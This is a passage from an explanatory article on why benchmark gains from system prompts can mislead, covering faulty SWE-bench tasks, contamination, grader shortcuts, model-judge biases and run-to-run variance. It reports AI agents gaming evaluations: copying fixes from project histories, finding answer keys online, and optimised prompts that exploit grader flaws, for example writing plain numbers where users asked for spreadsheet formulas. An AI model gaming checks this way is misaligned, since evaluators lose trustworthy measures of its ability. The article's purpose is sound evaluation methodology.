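Faults of this kind are common enough that, according to Lambert, most benchmarks level off at 90–95%. He gives the example of a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by experts. The question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson, a synthetic element that is probably a solid. People have made about five atoms of it. Faults can be much more widespread. *HyperLogic* cites an audit of FOLIO, an older logic test, in which correcting the labels changed models' accuracy by 11 to 23 points, more than most prompts are supposed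 to add.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tested its three instructions for GPT-4.1 on SWE-bench Verified. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks describes a fault in an open-source Python project, and the model's repair counts if it passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

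One reason was that the hidden tests reject some correct repairs. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the description leaves out.

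The other reason was contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or in what it can read during the test. The projects and their original repairs are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the repairs or descriptions, in places word for word.

If nobody can solve the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the highest attainable score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A co-creator of the benchmark wrote on Hacker News, under *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, that the best score was 93.9%, or about 470 tasks, which would have to include about 50 of the faulty ones. OpenAI's post suggests that models can solve such tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter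 called "edit_only" that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's chain of thought shows that it remembered the parameter from a particular version of the software.

Contamination may not explain the whole excess, because OpenAI's count includes extremely difficult tasks as well as impossible ones. The cap also depends on how accurately an audit identifies faulty items. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the research organisation's own runs, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" but gives an earlier estimate of only 5–10% faulty items. On that estimate the cap is 90–95%, so a score of 93.9% is not suspicious.

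OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

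A score of 80.3% is above the 70% cap, but some of these faults push scores up. Engineers who reviewed the tasks judged 34.1% of them broken, including 9.4% for which the fault they chose most often was that the tests check too little, so incomplete repairs pass. Counting only the other broken tasks gives a cap of about 75%, which is still below the best score. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after it caught models copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

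None of this refutes the gain OpenAI reported for its GPT-4.1 instructions. GPT-4.1 scored about 55%, well below any of these caps, and was tested on the same faulty tasks with and without the instructions. But a tester who repeated the experiment with a current model would find very little room for improvement, and couldn't be sure that any gain came from better programming.

### What a benchmark measures

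People who publish prompts usually claim to improve an ability, such as reasoning or programming, rather than a score. SWE-bench Verified tests only a narrow part of programming. Brand and Denain, who reviewed it for Epoch AI, say it is limited to simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed fixes that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them. An instruction that raises the pass rate may therefore not produce more fixes that a maintainer would accept.

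In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues examined the problem on a larger scale, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They applied two ideas from the social sciences: tests of the same ability should rank the models in a similar order (convergent validity), and those rankings should agree more than rankings from tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

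Tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge failed the second requirement. Rankings from a reasoning test and a knowledge test agreed about as well as rankings from two tests of the same kind, so a high score on a reasoning test is weak evidence of reasoning ability in particular. Many safety tests failed the first requirement. Rankings from different refusal tests were often almost unrelated, as were rankings from different bias tests.

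In an analysis of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. One widely used measure of bias, BBQ accuracy, agreed better with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. In a typical BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning, so a prompt that raises the score may not have made the model fairer.

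However, the study compares models, not prompts. Better models tend to be better at everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this general factor. A prompt can therefore affect scores on two tests differently even if both tests rank models in the same order.

A tester can apply the same two ideas to the prompt. If the prompt is supposed to improve reasoning, the tester can choose two reasoning tests with different answer formats and a test of factual recall, which the prompt should not affect. A gain on both reasoning tests but not on the factual one supports the claim. If all three scores rise by the same amount, the prompt is probably having a more general effect, such as making the model write its answers in the expected form.

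### When the model has already seen the questions

Contamination inflates scores, but that doesn't necessarily inflate the gain from a prompt. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 80 of 200 questions and gets all of those right under any prompt. On the other 120 it scores 60% without a protocol and 70% with one:

- without the protocol, 80 + 72 = 152 correct, or 76%;
- with the protocol, 80 + 84 = 164 correct, or 82%.

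The protocol appears to add six points, but it adds ten on questions that the model has to work out. The memorised questions inflate both totals and leave the protocol nothing to improve, so in this simple case contamination makes its effect look smaller than it is.

There is reason to doubt the simple case's assumption that the model recalls equally well under both prompts. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text with between 0 and 3,162 added copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to about zero, the level of models that had never seen the test.

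Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also disrupted recall, cutting the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. At the higher temperature, long solutions were much harder to reproduce than short ones. The largest of these models had only 344 million parameters and could not really do mathematics, so the figures won't apply to frontier models. But if recall depends on staying close to the memorised text, a protocol that forces the model to answer in five prescribed stages may disrupt it, making the protocol look worse than it is.

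Contamination occurs in models that people use. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the full question. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed 3.8%. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, neither model completed any problems.

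Researchers disagree about what this means for reported gains. Training the same Qwen model with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right, raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Lambert says that only contamination can explain this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists two rival explanations, a side effect of the training method and the general strength of the model, and considers the question open. But it finds that the studies agree that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. Gains from a system prompt on such a benchmark call for the same caution.

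### Prompts that help a model recall

OpenAI's investigation of SWE-bench Verified shows that the right prompt can bring out memorised answers. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to extract them from another model by varying the system prompt, the question and the opening words of the other model's reply. When one prompt asked Gemini 3 Flash for a task by its number in the benchmark, the model produced the task description and the fix, down to the line numbers. An ordinary prompt would do this far less often, because GPT-5 had the answers and was trying to extract them. Still, the result is a good reason not to name the benchmark in only one of the two prompts being compared.

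A prompt that raises scores on an old test without mentioning the test is harder to interpret. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) reported a striking case in October, in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They supplied the first words of each answer to base models, which are trained to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. When Olmo-3-7B, an open model, had to begin its answers with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. Beginning with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%. The researchers chose each cue using 30 separate training problems, without looking at the answers, and averaged the results over 32 attempts per question.

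More computation explains only part of the cue's gain. The cue lengthened Olmo's answers from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but Olmo still scored higher with the cue than without it when both had the same token limit. Other openings led to answers about twice as long as those with the cue, yet Olmo scored worse with them than with no cue.

The researchers traced the effect to the training data, where "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" in a 10-billion-token portion of that data and trained the model again. When its answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the unedited data. In a similar experiment, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", and the instruction "Think duck duck goose" worked about as well as "Think step by step".

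These experiments suggest that the cue makes the model imitate a kind of document rather than recall particular answers. They don't rule out recall, since the documents it imitates could include solutions to the test problems. The evidence against recall is stronger for Olmo, which also improved on a programming test, HumanEval. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found no sign of memorised MATH-500 problems in an OLMo model but did find it in Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the Qwen model in the cue experiment. The larger Qwen model improved on four mathematics tests but not on HumanEval. All the tests are older than both models in the cue experiment, so the obvious next step would be to try the cue on newer problems.

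Prompts for frontier models probably won't produce gains this large. Further training on problems with checkable answers raised Olmo's probability of choosing its cue unprompted from 14% to 65%, and the trained model scored 75% on MATH-500 without help. Reasoning models have had a lot of this training.

### Answers in the prompt and on the web

A prompt can also contain the answers, as happened in the MIT study and with one agent on the TAU-bench Airline leaderboard. Testers can check for this by searching the prompt for runs of words that also occur in the questions, which is how developers try to clean their training data. If they find any, they should drop the affected questions from both sides of the comparison. The search won't catch a paraphrase or a prompt that its author tuned on the test questions without quoting them.

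An agent with web access can find a test's answers while taking it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, handled six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older test that many exam-preparation sites have copied, the agent came across nearly a quarter of the questions together with their answers. On another test, MedQA, when the agent found a question with its answer, its current answer was right in 7.7% of cases just before the discovery and in 89.7% one step later.

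The effect on the total score was much smaller, at most 4% by the researchers' estimate. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so cheating could barely have raised its score. On MedXpertQA, a newer and harder test, searching raised the Alibaba agent's score by 12 points. The researchers detected leaked answers for only 23 of the 2,450 questions, which could account for about one of those points, so most of the gain seems to have been legitimate.

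Web access is a problem when comparing prompts if one prompt leads to more searching than the other. "Research the question thoroughly before you answer" is good advice, but it also gives the agent more chances to find the answer key. Similarly, it is reasonable to tell an agent to study a project's history before changing the code, but on SWE-bench that history can include the original repair. Lambert mentions an open model that looked for the repair there in 24% of its attempts. To address this, Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes any history from after the fault was reported. Where the task requires the web, a tester can save every page the agent opened and compare how often answers turned up under each prompt.

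### New, private and rewritten questions

The most direct remedy for contamination is to use questions written after the model's training data ended. New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, but that matters little when comparing two prompts, because both are tested on the same questions. A bigger difficulty is finding enough of them, since a new competition may supply only 30 problems. Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems automatically, which gives an unlimited supply of clean questions but tests only arithmetic. New questions can also end up in the training data of later models, and the medical agent found answers online even to recently published tests.

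Private questions stay uncontaminated longer, as long as nobody publishes them. The tester still has to send them to the company that runs the model, so their secrecy depends partly on that company's promises about data. Privacy doesn't keep a test difficult either. Akhtar and colleagues found private tests as saturated as public ones, though they examined only four private tests. More seriously, outsiders can't check a private test for wrong answer keys, and it took outside engineers to find the faults in the public SWE-bench tests. If the prompt's author owns the private test, readers have to take the result on trust. Having an independent person keep the questions and run both prompts would solve most of that problem.

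Rewriting is often the most practical option, because a tester can do it with any existing benchmark. The tester rewords each question or changes its numbers, works out the new answers, and runs both prompts on both versions. Suppose the results are:

| Questions | Plain model | With the prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| Rewritten | 62% | 64% | 2 points |

The plain model scored eight points lower on the new versions, so it had probably memorised some of the original questions, or the new versions are harder. The prompt's gain fell from eight points to two. If the two versions are equally hard, about six points of the original gain depended on the exact questions and would not help a user with a new problem.

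Rewording a problem may not stop a large model from using a memorised answer, so it is safer to change the numbers as well. But new numbers can make a problem much harder or leave it without a solution, and the new answer key may contain errors. It is therefore safer to have a second person solve a sample of the new versions before testing either prompt on them.

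## The grader: higher scores from answer format and style

Even with a fair baseline and fresh questions, a system prompt may raise a benchmark score without helping the model solve more problems. The score counts the answers that the grader accepted, and the grader may accept more answers just because the prompt changed how the model writes them.

### How graders turn an answer into a mark

The simplest grader is an exact-match program. It finds the final answer in the model's output, usually by looking for a set phrase or a pair of tags, and compares it with the answer key, ignoring details such as capital letters. It takes little compute and is consistent, but if the key is "1912" and the model writes "in 1912", the program may mark the answer wrong. A prompt that asks for the bare answer then raises the score without helping the model find the right date more often.

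Desai and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their scores with those in HELM, an older collection of benchmark results, for three models that appeared in both. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.25 on the four tests that used exact matching on freely written answers, and 0.74 on the other ten. These figures are rough because they come from only three models. The likely cause of the difference was format, since HELM had shown the models a few solved examples first and Desai and colleagues had not.

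Other graders run the model's code and check its output. The wording of the answer doesn't affect the score, but these graders check only what their tests cover, as the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified showed. A prompt can help the model by telling it which function names or file formats the tests expect.

Essays, advice and other open-ended answers have no answer key, so testers often use a second model as the judge. It either scores each answer or reads two answers and picks the better one. A model judge will accept "in 1912" when the expected answer is "1912", but an answer's style can sway its judgment.

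Each kind of grader therefore has its own evaluation shortcuts, which are behaviours that earn marks without showing the ability the test is meant to measure.

### One sentence against a whole optimised prompt

Zeng and colleagues' audit is the most thorough search for such shortcuts. They collected prompts and "skills" (instruction documents that an AI agent reads before it starts work) produced by optimising programs, some published and some from their own runs. They tested these texts on 12 benchmarks with three inexpensive models, GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Several gains exceeded 30 percentage points.

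Each text contained many instructions, so the gain could have come from all of them or from just one. An AI agent flagged the instructions that might explain the gain. The researchers checked these by hand, wrote the most likely one as a single rule, and added only that rule to the original prompt. They wrote the rule before running the test and didn't revise it afterwards. In the 27 combinations of model and benchmark where the optimised text had gained more than three points, the single rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

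The researchers then removed the shortcuts they had found on eight benchmarks by restoring the official grading, dropping faulty questions, or grading answers by meaning instead of exact wording. When they scored the same texts again, the median gain over 22 combinations fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

These are the gains for GPT-5.6 Luna, in percentage points over the original prompt:

| Benchmark | What the original evaluation rewarded | Optimised text | One rule | Optimised text after the repair |
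|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | A bare integer | 39.5 | 57.8 | 2.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Values instead of formulas | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One option that was always right | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA | A number without units or words | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
| DocVQA | The exact words of the document | 14.1 | 15.5 | −0.7 |
| SearchQA | The shortest possible answer | 9.1 | 6.4 | −0.1 |
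| HotpotQA | The shortest possible answer | 6.7 | 12.6 | 5.5 |

### AIME 2025: 55 points of formatting

All 30 answers in AIME 2025 are integers. The grader that came with one of the optimising programs accepted only a bare integer, so it marked a correct answer wrong if the model had wrapped it in LaTeX typesetting code.

GPT-5.4 nano scored 32.0% with the original prompt, or about 10 problems out of 30, and 87.3% with the optimised prompt, or about 26. A single rule about the answer format was enough to reach 86.7%, so the higher score is not evidence that the optimised prompt made the model much better at mathematics.

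Zeng and colleagues then changed the grader so that it removed the LaTeX before checking the number. The original prompt now scored 85.8% and the optimised one 87.7%. With the original prompt, the model had been solving nearly 26 of the 30 problems, but the first grader had marked fewer than 10 correct. Only 1.8 points of the 55.3-point gain remained, which is about half a problem per run and too little to distinguish from chance.

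The faulty grader also distorted the comparison between models. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 96.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna 11.5%, a difference of 85 points. With the repaired grader, they scored 96.7% and 80.3%. The optimised prompt did not raise the score of DeepSeek's model, which already wrote its answers in the accepted form. A tester who didn't know the grader was faulty might have concluded that the prompt improves reasoning in OpenAI's models but not in DeepSeek's.

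### Shortcuts that make the answer worse

The shortcut is harmless on AIME, where a bare integer is as good as one in LaTeX, but it can make the model's work worse on SpreadsheetBench. In that benchmark, the model edits a spreadsheet and a program compares the cells with a reference copy. The version of the grader that came with SkillOpt-Lite, one of the optimising programs, read the cells without recalculating them, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. The highest-scoring rule was to calculate each result separately and write the plain number into the cell, which raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 35.3% to 75.2%.

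In 151 of the 281 test tasks, the instructions ask for a formula. A plain number passes the test but won't change when the user updates the data, so on these tasks the higher-scoring prompt produces a worse spreadsheet. Recalculating the formulas before grading raised the original prompt's score to 69.4% and eliminated most of the gain. About six points remained, largely because LibreOffice, the recalculation software, can't evaluate some of the functions in the formulas, so plain numbers still had an advantage.

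In LiveMathematicianBench, the model must choose which of five statements is the strongest that can be proved. In 46 of the 106 test questions, one option states that one of the others is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. This option is always the right answer when it appears, so choosing it every time and leaving the other questions blank would score 43%. The three models scored between 29.0% and 38.9% with the original prompt. An optimised skill raised their scores to between 56.1% and 73.8%, but no model improved on the 60 questions without the option.

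The single rule often failed here. When the prompt contained only the rule, GPT-5.4 nano chose the giveaway option in 4% of the questions where that option was correct. With the full skill, it did so in 67%. The skill gave a reason for preferring the option, made it the default choice and repeated the instruction just before the final answer. A long prompt can therefore beat a one-line version by getting the model to take the shortcut more often. This could also explain an ablation that seems to show that every part of a long prompt is necessary.

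### Gains that survived

Some of the improvements were real. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The original grader rejected correct answers that contained extra words, but after the repair the optimised prompt still raised scores by 5.5 to 7.6 points, depending on the model. Zeng and colleagues repeated the optimisation with the repaired grader and traced the gain to better searching, as the share of relevant articles the model found rose by about 10 points.

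The researchers found no shortcut in HoVer, which tests how well models check claims against Wikipedia. Optimised prompts raised scores on it by 8 to 13 points through better search strategies. A single sentence telling the model to search for the people and things whose pages were still missing recovered 91% of the gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only 41% and 43% for the two OpenAI models.

PUPA tests whether a model can get help from an outside service without revealing the user's private details. GPT-5.4 nano rose from 73.6% to 91.9% with the optimised prompt, and to 92.9% with a single rule not to copy such details into the outside request. The researchers found no shortcut here either, so this looks like a useful change in behaviour that one sentence can produce.

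PUPA shows why the 90% figure should be interpreted carefully. The figure measures how much of a gain one sentence can reproduce, but such a gain can still be real, because some single sentences are good advice. Nine of the 27 combinations behind the figure come from benchmarks with no known shortcut. Results from the repaired graders are much better evidence that a gain was spurious.

The optimisers might also have found more real improvements if the graders had worked properly from the start. Zeng and colleagues tested this with two optimisers and two models on OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench. One gain on SpreadsheetBench was 5.8 points, from texts that avoided the functions LibreOffice can't handle. The other gains were at most 1.9 points. The researchers also found that the optimisers' scores were so noisy that they barely distinguished better candidates from worse ones, so small but real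 improvements may have gone unnoticed.

### How far the audit reaches

All three models in the audit are small or cheap. A frontier model might get more out of a long prompt, or it might follow the expected format without being told, which would make this kind of gain smaller. The published prompts from GEPA, the other main optimising program, were also written for an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, so their gains here were smaller than in the original paper.

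Zeng and colleagues chose each rule after reading the optimised texts. They acknowledge that the test therefore shows only that one sentence is enough to get the gain, and that the rest of a text may still contain something useful.

Some of the repairs also rely on model judges. Where the new grader marks answers by meaning, an answer that doesn't match the key exactly counts as correct if DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna both accept it. Both models were also being tested. If these judges are too lenient, they may raise the original prompt's score more than the optimised prompt's and make a real gain look smaller. On SearchQA, they accepted hedged answers such as "George Calvert (the 1st Lord Baltimore)". But comparing a short answer with a key is much easier than judging an essay, and the spreadsheet repair, which led to one of the largest drops, didn't use model judges.

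### Checking a grader by hand

Testers can look for the same problem in their own results by saving every output and reading the ones the grader marked wrong. In the invented test of 198 science questions, the grader marked 59 answers wrong for the plain model and 43 with the protocol. Suppose that 18 of the plain model's 59 don't give a letter in the form the grader looks for, and that 13 of those 18 are correct. With the protocol, only two answers have this problem, and one of them is correct. The corrected scores are 152 for the plain model and 156 with the protocol, so the protocol's gain falls from 16 questions to 4.

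Reading the answers marked wrong takes an hour or two and requires no new runs. The tester should ideally not know which prompt produced each answer, because someone who hopes for a gain may judge one prompt's answers more leniently. The tester should also check some of the answers that the grader marked correct, in case it accepts wrong ones.

*Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) offers a useful way to report the problem: it gives one accuracy that counts unreadable answers as wrong and another that leaves them out. The models it tests read about a planned product or policy change and recommend one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. One small model scored 6% by the first method and 20% by the second, because 35 of its 50 answers were unreadable. Random guessing would also score 20%, so the model's readable answers were as accurate as guesses, although the 6%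 figure suggests it did worse.

Format problems can reduce a score to zero. Khedar and colleagues trained a larger model for the task, and it scored 0% on 11 cases with a general prompt but 73% with the prompt it had been trained to expect. Under the general prompt, the tested models gave labels such as "rollback" that weren't on the list.

Their main experiment added a block of text that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging. On 50 past cases, it raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 46% to 80%, Claude Opus 4.8's from 44% to 68% and GPT-5.2's from 38% to 66%. This addition is harder to classify, but it seems closer to missing information than to a formatting trick, since even a human expert couldn't know where "revise" ends and "mitigate" begins without a definition. The improvement is useful to a company that works with these five labels, but it doesn't show that the models became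 better at predicting how the public would react.

### What model judges like

A model judge's own preferences affect the comparison. Desai and colleagues found a link between scoring format and model rankings, and it was strongest for tests with a model judge. Once they accounted for scoring format, whether tests shared a subject made no detectable difference.

Answer length is the best-known suspected cause of higher scores, and recent evidence on it is mixed. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five models judge pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini 2.5 models tended to choose the longer answer, GPT-4o showed no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no connection between length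 and verdict in 21 judges, with correlations of about 0.01 or less.

The two studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, in which the longer one may contain more substance or more padding. A judge that rewards substance and marks down padding could show no overall preference for length. Newer models do seem to mark down padding. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested judges from 2024 and 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five of the 2026 judges gave a better answer a lower score when it was padded. A prompt that makes a model wordier may therefore raise its score with one judge and lower it with another.

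Structure has had a stronger effect. Soumik also presented the same content as plain prose and as markdown with headings, lists and bold type. On 30 such pairs, four of the five judges chose the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human sample is tiny and the judges are from 2024 and 2025, but the result is relevant because many system prompts ask for this kind of structure.

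Confident wording matters less when one answer is plainly wrong. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote wrong answers to sound certain and correct ones to sound hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer in 99.0% of 500 pairs, and two open models did so in about 92% to 93%. Professional formatting on the wrong answer also misled the judges only occasionally. They made many more mistakes when the wrong answer cited made-up studies and institutions. Claude's accuracy was then 78.8%, and that of the weakest judge, Gemma 4 26B, was 51.0%, close to chance.

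The citation figures probably overstate the effect, because some of the questions may be hard and the results don't include the judges' accuracy on the same pairs without the citations. But a warning about fake authority raised Claude's accuracy to 90.6%, so the citations must have caused a good part of the errors. In a 2026 study by Lukassen and colleagues, by contrast, judges tended to rate a better answer less favorably when it carried an invented citation. Some of those citations were implausible, which may explain the result.

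Emotional tone still affects the newest judges. Lukassen and colleagues paired a clear answer with a less clear one, then padded one of the two or rewrote it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. On average, these changes lowered the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked the clearer answer from 97% to 84%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's rate from 94% to 77%. The researchers acknowledge that an emotional rewrite may also make an answer less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. The result matters for personas because they usually change the tone of everything the model writes.

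### Why style matters so much when comparing prompts

A judge is easiest to sway when two answers are about equally good. Lukassen and colleagues measured this in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, so its confidence can be measured. In most of their tests, an irrelevant change reversed 30% of the least confident verdicts but only 3% of the most confident ones. The exceptions were changes to tone and citations, which reversed even confident verdicts.

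Two answers from the same model, one with a system prompt and one without, are often close in quality. Suppose a new prompt adds headings and lists but doesn't improve the content, and in 40% of comparisons the judge sees no real difference and picks the tidier answer. In the other 60%, each side wins half the time. The new prompt then wins 40% + 30% = 70% of the comparisons, although its answers are no better.

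Using the same model on both sides of a comparison doesn't prevent format and style from raising scores. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on how AI companions use memory, notes that a procedure can change a model's style in ways that a judge favours. It adds that shorter answers don't prove that length no longer matters.

Some precautions take little effort. The tester can show each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. Most judges of 2026 hardly react to order, but Lukassen and colleagues found that all eight of the typed decision models reacted to it. Removing the markdown from both answers takes away the effect of structure. Yin and colleagues also had judges check their own verdicts for signs of bias and then decide again, which improved the results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias.

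The judge shouldn't know which answer came from the new prompt, or what anyone else thinks of it. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with database access both confirmed that an AI agent had correctly moved all 200 rows, but the judge that had been given a false "expert" assessment beforehand still failed the agent.

Finally, people should grade a sample of the same pairs. A judge's general record is a poor substitute, because raw agreement rates overstate how reliable it is. Norman and colleagues calculate that a judge that agrees with humans 85% of the time on one popular benchmark has a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also found two judges that almost always repeated their own verdicts but clearly favoured answers in one position, so a judge's consistency is weak evidence that it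 is right.

### The Hammerstein prompt: 36 wins out of 36

In *100%, then I tried to break it*, Weiss describes a system prompt of about 2,400 tokens based on the German general Kurt von Hammerstein-Equord. The general classified officers as clever or stupid and as lazy or industrious, and wanted the clever, lazy ones in command. The prompt tells the model to apply this scheme to its own work, raise questions that need checking, and reject badly framed requests.

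Weiss put six strategy questions from his own conversations to three leading models, with and without the prompt. Model judges from different companies compared the answers without being told which was which. They preferred the answers written with the prompt in all 36 comparisons. He then added four general questions, and the result was 48 out of 48.

The judges preferred these answers, and chance is not a plausible explanation, even though the comparisons came from only a few questions. Weiss found that GPT-5's answers still won when they were shorter with the prompt, and that the prompt's lead barely changed when he removed a marking criterion that rewarded following the Hammerstein scheme. These checks don't rule out a preference for the prompt's blunt, organised style. Weiss also didn't test a placebo prompt, such as 2,400 tokens of ordinary advice on giving frank and well-structured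 answers.

Weiss then looked for a task whose outcome no judge could influence. He chose Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play all seven countries in two games. Austria had the Hammerstein prompt in one of them. The prompt visibly changed how Austria negotiated, but Italy attacked Austria in the third year of both games, in almost the same way, and Austria finished each with two supply centres, one fewer than it started with.

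Weiss concludes that the prompt improves the model's reasoning but not necessarily its results. His evidence doesn't show that the reasoning improved, because it only shows which answers the judges liked. One pair of games is also far too little to show that the prompt has no effect on play. Strategy problems with known solutions would test reasoning better, and dozens of games would be needed to test play.

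### When better formatting is a real benefit

Format often matters to users as well as graders. If a company's software accepts only a bare number from the model, a prompt that reliably produces one may keep the product from failing. Similarly, two of the most successful skills in Zeng and colleagues' experiments instructed the agent to use the exact function names in the task instead of inventing more natural ones. Using those names satisfies hidden tests, but it also lets other programs call the functions.

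It is useful to compare what the grader requires with what the person or program receiving the answer requires. On AIME, only the grader required the LaTeX. In the spreadsheet tasks, many users had asked for the formulas that the grader ignored. For advice and explanations, readers may well find a structured answer easier to use. If the claim is that people like the answers more, the right test is a blind comparison by people.

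## Run-to-run variance: how large a difference chance can produce

A model's score on the same test varies from run to run, even if the grader makes no mistakes, because some of the model's answers change. Suppose again that the plain model in the invented test always gets 90 questions right, always gets 38 wrong and has a 70% chance on each of the other 70. Two runs with the same prompt would then disagree on about 29 questions, and about one time in six their totals would differ by eight or more. Half of those differences would favour the second run, so someone who added a useless sentence to the prompt before that run would have about a one in twelve chance of seeing a gain of at least four percentage points.

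### Five sources of variation

Random sampling of answers is only one reason why scores vary. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates it from the choice of questions:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from changing answers

A benchmark is a sample of the possible questions, and another sample would be slightly easier or harder. In Wang's example, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, B's lead means very little, because each score would typically change by about five on a new set of 100 questions. Rerunning the same test wouldn't reveal this variation, since the scores would be 50 and 52 every time.

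The other three sources are the hardware and software that run the model, hidden text that the company adds to the prompt (such as the current date), and the wording of the prompt itself. The same instructions could be worded in many ways, each with a slightly different score.

| Source | Do repeated runs average it out? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | No | More questions, and the same ones for both prompts |
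| Random sampling of answers | Yes | More runs |
| Hardware and batching | Only if conditions vary between runs | Alternating between the two prompts on the same service |
| Hidden prompt text | Only if the text varies between runs | Running both prompts on the same days |
| Wording | No | Several versions of each prompt |

### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

Identical requests often produce different answers even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the word it rates as most likely. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, explains that computers round their results as they calculate, so the order of the calculations affects the last digits. That order depends on the hardware and on how many requests it is processing together. If two words are almost tied, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from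 that word.

tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) describes a test by the AI company Thinking Machines, which sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers. With software that always calculates in the same order, all 1,000 were identical. That software has a cost: LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%.

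The effect on scores varies a lot. *Instability Floors* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which hardware and batching alone changed accuracy by up to nine points. In its own tests at temperature 0, the variation disappeared for three of four models on local machines, but a little remained for the fourth and for a model on a commercial service.

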